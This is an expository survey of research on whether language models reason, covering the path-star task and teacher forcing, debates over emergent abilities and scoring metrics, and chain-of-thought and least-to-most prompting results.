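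Marcus has credited improvements in AI systems to their symbolic parts. He stresses that part of Claude Code is a large IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack from one peg to another. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95 percent of attempts with three blocks and 78 percent with four, a size it had not seen. The best purely neural robot model succeeded in 34 percent with three blocks and failed with four. Marcus notes that the hybrid was purpose-built, and he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point, "not a panacea".

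The results of autumn 2026 cast more doubt on this account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and 99 percent with a different software setup around the model. The test's organisers reported that Astra kept compact symbolic notes on each game, recording positions, lengths and the effect of each control. Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" and named robustness as the key unknown. The notes support his view that good reasoning needs symbols, but Astra wrote them itself. If a network can learn to produce its own symbolic models, engineers may not need to supply them.

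In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but emphasises the months of guidance from Alpöge and the help of Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts that the method will carry over to fields where nobody can check answers mechanically, and compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue. He had been more evenly balanced in October, when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI's new mathematical results could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all.

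His point about checking is a good one, but it concerns where the method will work more than whether the network reasons. Lean rejects invalid steps, but a language model and a mathematician still had to propose the valid ones. Marcus now mostly holds the moderate view that networks trained on text are useful components and that reliability comes from what surrounds them.

### Context-directed extrapolation

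Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that a language model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation, and they reject both the parrot view and the view that scale produces advanced reasoning. A base model needs worked examples in the prompt to direct it, as in the a + b + 1 problem, while a plain request is enough for an instruction-tuned model.

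The account explains three kinds of behaviour with one mechanism. A model appears to parrot when the task closely resembles its training data. It appears to reason when the task is new but the prompt points to relevant patterns. It makes things up when the prompt doesn't trigger the right patterns or the data never contained them.

To describe how far this falls short of human reasoning, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a scale from education research that runs from Remember through Understand and Apply to Create. A student who understands verbs can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar ones. A linguist who applies that understanding can work out which words are verbs in an unknown language. The researchers place language models at Understand. In the a + b + 1 example, the person who wrote the prompt did the harder work of identifying the generalization by choosing the examples,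 and the model only followed it.

The evidence is mixed. Models can classify film reviews even when the prompt replaces "positive" and "negative" with "Foo" and "Bar", which suggests they can treat a label as a variable. They can also complete a repeated pattern of random tokens, but they do this less well when the tokens are rare in the training data, whereas a true variable would work equally well with any token. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 35.6 percent of problems, against 78 percent for people. When researchers consistently replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, its success rate when given no examples fell to zero.

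The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes a similar test of GPT-4. Python counts the items of a list from zero, so in the list *orange, banana, apple*, item 1 is *banana*. Researchers asked GPT-4 to run code in an invented version of Python that differs only in counting from one, so that item 1 is *orange*. GPT-4 was much less accurate than in ordinary Python, but often above chance on tasks of this sort. The researchers concluded that memorization and reasoning lie on a continuum, which is close to the moderate view.

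Context-directed extrapolation is hard to refute. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues count a success as Apply only if memory is an unlikely explanation and guidance from the prompt could not account for it. Few results could meet both conditions, since nobody can inspect the training data of most models and every model has a prompt. They also maintain that reasoning models such as o1 are only better guided, not different in kind. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2025, but it is much less so now, because writing a new proof that runs to millions of checked lines is applying procedures to an unseen problem in the ordinary sense of the words. Their account may still be right about base models.

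### Teacher forcing

None of this explains why prediction should fall short. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists some proposed causes of models' basic cognitive failures. Some researchers blame the next-token objective for favouring pattern completion over deliberate reasoning, while others blame the attention mechanism for spreading its focus too thinly on complex tasks. Ordinary models have both, so it is rarely clear which one caused a failure, but a small artificial task can separate the two.

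The task in question tests teacher forcing, the practice of giving the network the correct earlier tokens at every step of training.

A familiar objection is that a model in use has to continue from its own tokens, so small error rates add up over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider this the lesser problem, because a model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step has learned the task, and a program that checks its work and backs up after mistakes could recover the answer. They worry more that teacher forcing can prevent a network from learning accurate prediction in the first place, in which case a checking program would not help.

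### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan's task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate arms lead out from a central start node. The network receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, which is the end of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal, node by node.

Consider a graph with two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The network receives

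5→1, 3→9, 7→3, 1→8, 7→5, 9→4; start 7, goal 8

and should answer 7 5 1 8. Under teacher forcing, it learns the three nodes after the start as follows:

| Correct answer so far | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | trace back from the goal: 1 leads to 8, and 5 leads to 1 |
| 7 5 | 1 | find the connection that begins with 5 |
| 7 5 1 | 8 | find the connection that begins with 1 |

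The only real choice is between 3 and 5, since both follow 7. To make it, the network has to work backwards from the goal before writing anything. The later nodes don't require this, because the correct previous node is already in the input and a single lookup gives the next one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The shortcut works even with infinite training data, so more examples of the same kind won't remove it.

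Once the network has the shortcut, it learns nothing about tracing back from the later nodes, so it can learn this only from the error at the first node. Suppose that tracing back takes three lookups and that the network could use any of ten operations for each. There are 1,000 combinations, and only the fully correct one predicts the first node better than chance, so getting two of the three lookups right does not lower the loss. This argument is informal, as Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge.

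They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a network with a different design from the transformer. Each trained on graphs of one shape and faced new graphs of that same shape. All three scored about what they would have scored by picking an arm at random. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent of paths entirely correct, with the start node included in the arm length:

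| Arms | Nodes per arm | Random choice | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Earlier answer tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

To confirm that the networks used the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. On the graphs in the table's first three rows and on the long one, all three networks followed the arm starting there to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training GPT-2 Large on the first node alone also gave chance accuracy. So the networks fail because the shortcut handles the rest of the answer and the first node is too little to learn from, not because the shortcut corrupts something they would otherwise have learned.

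The column for paths written backwards is the most informative. Only one connection leads back at each step from the goal, so every token is an easy lookup. These networks solved the task almost perfectly with the same design, next-token loss and teacher forcing. This result agrees with Malach's theorem, which also requires the intermediate steps to come before the answer. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also worked, but only for GPT-2 Large on the easier graphs and for the small transformer on the very easiest.

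Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that ordinary text has the same problem. A novelist may plan a revelation before writing the betrayal it explains, but a network reading left to right can predict the revelation from the betrayal without learning to plan. They did not test this, and they leave open whether the problem matters for everyday text or for much larger models.

### The reply from Toronto

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary transformers can learn the task after small changes. He trained small networks from scratch on a continual supply of new graphs, confirmed that they failed even on graphs with nine nodes, and then varied the training.

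One change that worked was to pick the target at random from the nodes along the arm instead of always using the last one. In the example above, the network can find the first step directly if the target is 5, but it has to trace back once if the target is 1 and twice if it is 8. The network learns part of the procedure from the short cases, which it can reuse in the longer ones. Mixing arms of different lengths had the same effect. Masking some of the earlier answer tokens also worked, as did training on certain branching trees and testing on plain arms.

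In several of these setups, the networks learned the task even though the shortcut was still available. Frydenlund therefore argues that the supervision caused the original difficulty, because the training examples revealed so much that the networks never practiced the smaller steps on which the first decision depends. He calls this "supervision adulteration".

Another of his experiments casts doubt on whether planning was the difficulty. He had networks first write a list that paired the first node of each arm with its last. Some correctly produced an arm's first node but could not find its last, although this requires only following connections, not choosing between arms. The networks solved the task in only 4 of 80 such trials.

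The design of the network also matters. In the transformers used for language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a network needs different procedures depending on which of two connections it reads first. When Frydenlund listed each arm's connections in order, while still interleaving the arms, networks learned some of the graphs with no other change. Mamba also reads from left to right, so its failure in the earlier study does not rule out left-to-right processing as a cause.

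The failure therefore lies mainly in the supervision. The next-token objective contributes by letting easy later tokens absorb most of the training signal, and the left-to-right design makes the problem worse, but neither makes the task impossible. However, all of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and his graphs never had more than 15 nodes per arm. When he tried the random-target method under conditions like those of the original study, only 3 of 20 trials succeeded. He has refuted the claim that a model cannot learn this task through next-token training, but he has not shown that the model learns a method that works at any size.

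Nobody designs the training signal in ordinary text, but web pages contain problems of many lengths, with and without their steps, so they may well provide the graded practice that the original star graphs lacked. Frydenlund therefore expects the problem to be less severe for complex tasks, but neither study trained a model on such text.

### Predictions about larger models

Critics of both kinds cite much the same failures: models that lose their place in long sequences, the reversal curse (failing to answer "B is A" after training on "A is B"), and the drops in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Such failures in one model cannot tell the two versions apart. They make different predictions about what happens as base models grow:

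| Test | Strong version | Moderate version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems | accuracy rises | accuracy rises |
| The same problems with new content | a clear drop remains at every size | the drop shrinks as the training text covers more cases |
| Problems longer than those in training | accuracy collapses soon after the longest trained length | direct answers collapse, but written steps or a program extend the range |
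| Tasks that need an unfamiliar combination of steps | failure at every size | failure until a prompt, tool or further training supplies the combination |

If prediction at scale is enough, the drops in the second and third rows should shrink towards zero, and larger models should manage the fourth row without help. The moderate version would then be wrong about the need for an assembler, and the strong version would be entirely wrong.

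The path-star studies suggest that a larger network trained on the same uninformative examples should still fail, as the pretrained GPT-2 Large did, while a small network trained on graded examples may succeed. Comparisons between model sizes are therefore hard to interpret when the larger model also saw more varied text, as it usually has.

Single failures are also easy to find in models of any size. If each new model breaks down on problems twice as long as those that defeated the last, the results can be cited as evidence of either failure or progress. A fairer test is to give base models of different sizes the same problems in familiar and altered forms, and measure how the gap in performance between the two forms changes with size.

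## Do reasoning abilities appear suddenly with scale?

As language models grow, their average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which developers can extend to estimate how well a larger model will predict text. In the early 2020s, some abilities did not seem to follow a smooth curve. Models scored near zero on a task across a range of sizes, and then a still larger model could do it. If reasoning arrives this way, one model's failures are poor evidence about the next. Larger models might then succeed where current ones fail, but it would be hard to forecast what a new model will do.

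### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. (The first author is the same Jason Wei who described next-word prediction as multi-task learning.) It follows that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the scores of smaller models. On a graph of score against size, the line stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Their list of cases includes these:

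| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Solving mathematics word problems better with chain-of-thought than without | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion |
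| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

These models date from 2020 to 2022, and the thresholds are now history. They were also looser than the table suggests. When OpenAI tested GPT-3, it gave each size of the model 2,000 problems of each kind, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and accepted only exact answers. The four largest sizes got these percentages right:

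| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| 13 billion | 56 | 8 | 7 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80 | 29 |

At 13 billion parameters, the supposed threshold for three-digit arithmetic, the model still got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong. The threshold is the size at which the score first rises from near zero, and the model became competent only at larger sizes.

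Factors other than size also matter. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data, including more code. The way a model writes its answer can matter even more. When other researchers trained LaMDA models specifically on eight-digit addition, writing out the intermediate steps began to help at 40 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 needed to add four-digit numbers directly. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 had no special training in addition, but it fits Malach's theorem, in which written steps make hard functions easy to learn.

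GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word senses (the last row of the first table), even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its left-to-right design or the next-token objective itself might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design and objective, and at 540 billion parameters it scored well above chance, so GPT-3's failure did not reflect a limit of the method.

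### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create most of these jumps by the way they score answers. Arithmetic tests usually report exact-match accuracy, the same all-or-nothing scoring that tests of length generalization use. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. Then

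P(whole answer right) = p^L

Suppose also that p rises steadily as models grow. For a ten-token answer, the results would look like this:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

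The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall with each row, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, and a researcher looking only at that score would conclude that it could not do the task at all. The formula also predicts that accuracy on longer answers jumps later, as it did for GPT-3 on addition.

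Schaeffer and his co-authors checked the idea on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned version, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. Scoring by exact match produced sharp jumps on the longer answers. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the jumps turned into steady improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. LaMDA's jumps under that metric disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared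 gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that bigger models do perform better, but that nobody had evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

The arithmetic evidence is weaker than the argument. OpenAI made only four sizes of GPT-3 publicly available, and the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from these models whether improvement was steady across that 26-fold gap. Edit distance also gives credit for estimating. A model that answers 7,900 to 4,812 + 3,145 gets two of the four digits right (the sum is 7,957), but it has estimated the sum without adding. A smooth curve may therefore reflect better estimates rather than better addition.

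Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. Schaeffer and colleagues could attribute those jumps to multiple-choice grading, but in some cases later evidence goes against that explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

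The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists more tasks on which performance jumps under other metrics, including modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It also criticizes the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their review of BIG-Bench, which divides the range of results by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the range is 85 and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the cutoff for emergence, although most people would call the change from 20 to 90 a jump.

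Specialists now think the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability, but not all of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the inner workings of networks, and point to other jumps that appear in continuous metrics and in networks' internal representations.

### Tasks in which every step has to be right

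A sudden improvement can matter to users even if it appears only because of exact-match scoring. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost certain. Both measurements are correct, but in a race the athlete has to clear the hurdle.

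Barak argues that most reasoning requires every step to be right, because one wrong step in a long chain of thought can throw off all the later ones. A proof is of little use if only 95 percent of its lines are valid. The underlying skill may therefore grow gradually while the ability to finish a task really does arrive within a narrow range of scale.

The same formula shows why tiny error rates matter in long tasks:

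| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

All three models would score 99 percent or more on a test of single steps, so such a test would barely separate them. On a 1,000-step task, the first would practically never finish, while the third would finish nine times in ten. When the error rate e is small, the length in the last column is about 0.69/e, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long.

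The formula shows the general shape of the curve but often predicts accuracy poorly, because mistakes are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gets every token right in 80 percent of its ten-token answers and every token wrong in the rest. Its accuracy is 80 percent both per token and per answer, but the formula would give 11 percent per answer. A model that notices and repairs its wrong steps will also do better than the formula predicts. Recovering from mistakes may therefore matter as much for robustness as making fewer of them.

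### Predicting jumps from small models

Barak also argues that a smooth curve does not always help forecasters, because people may not know which steps a task breaks into, or how reliable each has to be, until a model has solved it. Developers might predict a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

Researchers have since made some progress by measuring small models more finely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that estimates the probability that a model solves an individual problem, however small that probability is. Forecasters can extrapolate from a rise from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 10,000, which a test of a hundred questions would probably record as zero both times. The paper also cites evidence that abilities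 follow the pretraining loss more closely than the number of parameters, which would explain why PaLM's thresholds were lower than GPT-3's.

Barez and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers train small models further on the target task so that the ability appears in weaker models than usual. They measure how far this shift depends on the amount of extra training, and use the pattern to predict when the ability will appear without any. With small models alone, this "emergence law" can predict whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation. But GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters used about 13 times the computation of the 13-billion version, so the law would not have covered the step at which accuracy on three-digit addition went from 8 to 80 percent. Barez and colleagues also caution that researchers found nearly all the claimed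 early warnings inside networks after they knew what had happened.

Randomness in training makes forecasting even harder. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of each size, varying only their random starting weights and the order of their data. The networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer's digits reversed and markers to help line up the digits, and then faced 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that failed.

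Increasing the network's size mainly raised the chance that a training run ended up in the high-scoring group. Suppose, hypothetically, that successful runs score 80 percent and failed runs 5, and that the chance of success is 20, 50 and 90 percent at three sizes. The average score rises gradually, from 20 to 42.5 to 72.5. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size might get 5, 5 and 80 and report an emergent ability, while another might get 80 every time. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their data. They still saw the two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the metric alone did not create them. Large models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so it is unclear how many well-known jumps are partly due to luck.

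### Sudden learning during training

Models can be scaled by training them longer as well as by making them larger. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers or finding the shortest path through a network of points. They used ordinary next-token training, with the loss computed only on the answer. On six tasks, the loss barely moved over a wide range of computation and then fell steeply. On 16-bit addition, it stayed roughly constant and then dropped to nearly zero. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that jumps come from the choice of metric, because the next-token loss itself fell suddenly.

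Binary addition shows how an ability can appear suddenly. Each digit of the sum depends on two input digits and a carry, and is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The carry is 1 a quarter of the time at the second place, three-eighths at the third and seven-sixteenths at the fourth, and approaches one half. A network that combines the two input digits perfectly but ignores the carry is therefore right only slightly more than half the time in most places, so its loss hardly improves. The loss falls substantially only when the network also accounts for the carry.

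The features did form before the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the carry from the network's internal activity, and these began to succeed, at least for the early digits, while the loss was still flat. They then removed the direction that held the carry from the activity of a finished 16-bit network. The loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Results for other features were less consistent. Removing information about the next input digit made no difference at 16 bits but ruined the network at 32, and some of the early features faded after the drop, perhaps because the networks found another way to represent them.

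*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports the same pattern in transformers of one or two layers, whose attention shifted gradually towards the relevant tokens before the loss suddenly fell. This shows that next-token training can produce abrupt learning, but the networks were tiny and trained on only one task, so it is unclear how often this happens on web text.

The total loss of a large model falls smoothly even if individual skills arrive in steps. One explanation, which Barez and colleagues set out, is that a model learns many skills, each useful for a different share of the text. It learns the common ones early and the rare ones late, and thousands of small steps at different times add up to a smooth slope. Induction heads are a well-known example of such a step. These are the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences, so that after reading A B C A B it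 predicts C. In a 2022 study, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models became much better at using earlier context in the same period, yet the total loss showed only a small bump.

### Rules and better approximations

Exact-match curves show how often a model is right but not how it reaches its answers. One network might add by carrying but get 1 percent of digits wrong, while another might have no general procedure and guess each digit from similar sums with 99 percent accuracy. Both would get ten-digit answers right about 90 percent of the time. If per-digit accuracy had risen gradually to 99 percent in each, both would show the same jump in exact-match accuracy.

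GPT-3's arithmetic is hard to place between these two. OpenAI searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in the test and found only 17, so the model had not memorized the answers. It often erred by failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But its accuracy fell from 100 percent on two-digit sums to 80 percent on three digits, about 25 percent on four digits and under 10 percent on five. Carrying works the same way at every digit, and a person who had mastered it would not lose accuracy so quickly. The jump with scale most likely reflected a partial procedure that became less reliable as the numbers grew.

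Some jumps have little to do with reasoning. To score on MMLU, one of the 2022 examples, a model needs knowledge of the subject and the habit of answering with the letter of an option. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of small base models from Alibaba, reset part of the last layers at random and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some of the 80 restarts of the 0.5-billion-parameter model never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time. A graph of accuracy against size would therefore show a large rise, mostly because the larger model learned the format more reliably.

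*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the possibility that larger models are simply better at using the examples in a prompt and at following instructions. The threshold for a task would then be the scale at which a model understood what the test required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds under a different metric, different test items and a different prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the network that explains it. Few of the 2022 examples have passed all four checks.

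Grokking comes closest to passing the last test. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, and the networks soon memorized the training examples but stayed near chance on new ones. After a long plateau, their accuracy on new examples rose sharply. The researchers inspected the networks and found that a general method based on trigonometric identities had been developing throughout the plateau, and that accuracy jumped as this method replaced the memorized answers. Here a jump did mark the arrival of a rule, but the researchers could establish that only by inspecting the networks. The training also differed greatly from ordinary pretraining, because the networks saw a small closed set of problems many times over.

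Changing the test can also reveal whether a network has learned a rule, without inspecting its internals. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, single-layer networks got perfect scores on numbers of the lengths they had trained on. No matter how wide they were, they failed on 40-digit numbers, which were five digits longer than any in training. With three layers, some networks began to succeed. Scores on the familiar lengths did not distinguish the networks that could extend the procedure from those that couldn't.

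## What chain-of-thought prompting adds

The models that suddenly went from failing arithmetic tests to passing them usually had to answer immediately. In 2022, researchers found that many of them did far better when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

### The method of 2022

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Their prompts contained a few solved problems, each with its working written out before the answer. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the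 ordinary prompt, it answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (instruction-tuned) | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
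| GPT-3 (instruction-tuned) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM is the most informative of the three, because Google had trained it only to predict text. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the largest version's score with no further training. The smallest models did slightly worse with it, because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. Wei and colleagues reported that gains appeared at around 100 billion parameters, although PaLM's score had already tripled at 62 billion.

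Two further tests involved symbols. In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The examples in the prompt had two words or two people, and the researchers then tested the models on three and four. PaLM got these percentages right on last letters, with working:

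| Parameters | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 18 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 62 billion | 85 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| 540 billion | 99 | 94.8 | 63.0 |

Without written steps, the largest model, PaLM, got 7.6 percent right on two words and failed on longer names, so the steps extended its range. But even with them, it failed on a third of the four-word lists. A person who can do three words wouldn't fail that often on four, so PaLM had at best an unreliable version of the rule. Longer sequences also lowered accuracy on coin flips, though written steps still helped.

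### "Let's think step by step"

The examples may have taught the models the procedure. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed them. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the answer. This approach is called zero-shot, because the prompt contains no solved examples. With an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, the percentages were:

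| Task | Direct answer | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Four possible coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The sentence also raised the largest PaLM's GSM8K score from 12.5 to 43.0 percent. That model was not instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning did not cause the gain. The GPT-3 model did better with eight worked examples than with the sentence, scoring 48.7 percent on GSM8K.

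The model's baseline score of 12.8 percent on the coin-flip task should have raised suspicion, because guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50 percent. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the direct answer with the words "The answer is", the model scored 53.8 percent. With the same words after the reasoning, it scored 87.8 percent. This change in how they collected the answers reduced the gain from thinking step by step from 79 points to 34.

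### Least-to-most prompting

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tried to fix the decline in performance on longer problems. Their method has the model break a problem into smaller ones and solve them in order, using each answer to help solve the next.

For the last-letter task, the chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts used the same two example lists, "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning". The chain-of-thought prompt worked out the second list from the beginning, taking the last letters k, e and g to make "keg". The least-to-most prompt started from the previous answer, adding the g from "learning" to the "ke" from "think, machine". With least-to-most prompting, the researchers then gave the model longer and longer portions of a new list and added each answer to the prompt. At each step, the model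 only had to add one letter to a string it already had.

They tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on 500 lists of each length:

| Words in the list | Answers only | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

If a model had the same chance of error on each word at every length, its accuracy on 12 words would be the cube of its accuracy on 4. For chain-of-thought prompting that would be 60 percent, about twice the actual score. For least-to-most prompting it would be 83 percent, and the actual score was 74 percent. Chain-of-thought therefore became less reliable per word as the lists grew, while least-to-most stayed nearly as reliable. Most of the remaining errors with least-to-most came from dropping or doubling a letter while joining strings.

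Least-to-most prompting did even better on SCAN, a test that translates commands into sequences of actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. When the test commands required longer sequences than the training commands, ordinary chain-of-thought got 16.2 percent right and least-to-most got 99.7 percent. But much of this accuracy depended on the prompts, which contained 14 examples that Zhou and colleagues had chosen to cover the meaning of every command and eight more that showed how to break commands up. A separate script then expanded the model's shorthand into the final sequence.

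These results all come from 2022 models, and current systems write out long chains of reasoning without a chain-of-thought prompt. The results are still useful mainly because some of those models had little or no training in reasoning beyond next-word prediction.

### Serial computation and a pointer-following example

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the network can take before producing the next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, however hard the question is. If the network writes an intermediate result, it gets another pass through all its layers for the next token, and it can read the result from the text instead of computing it again.

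Following pointers is a simple case. Eight boxes each contain the number of another box:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside | 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose a network must find the box reached after five moves from box 4. It can write out the steps as 1, 5, 3, 8, 6, where each token needs a single lookup and the last one is the answer. A chain of 1,000 moves needs more steps, but no step is harder.

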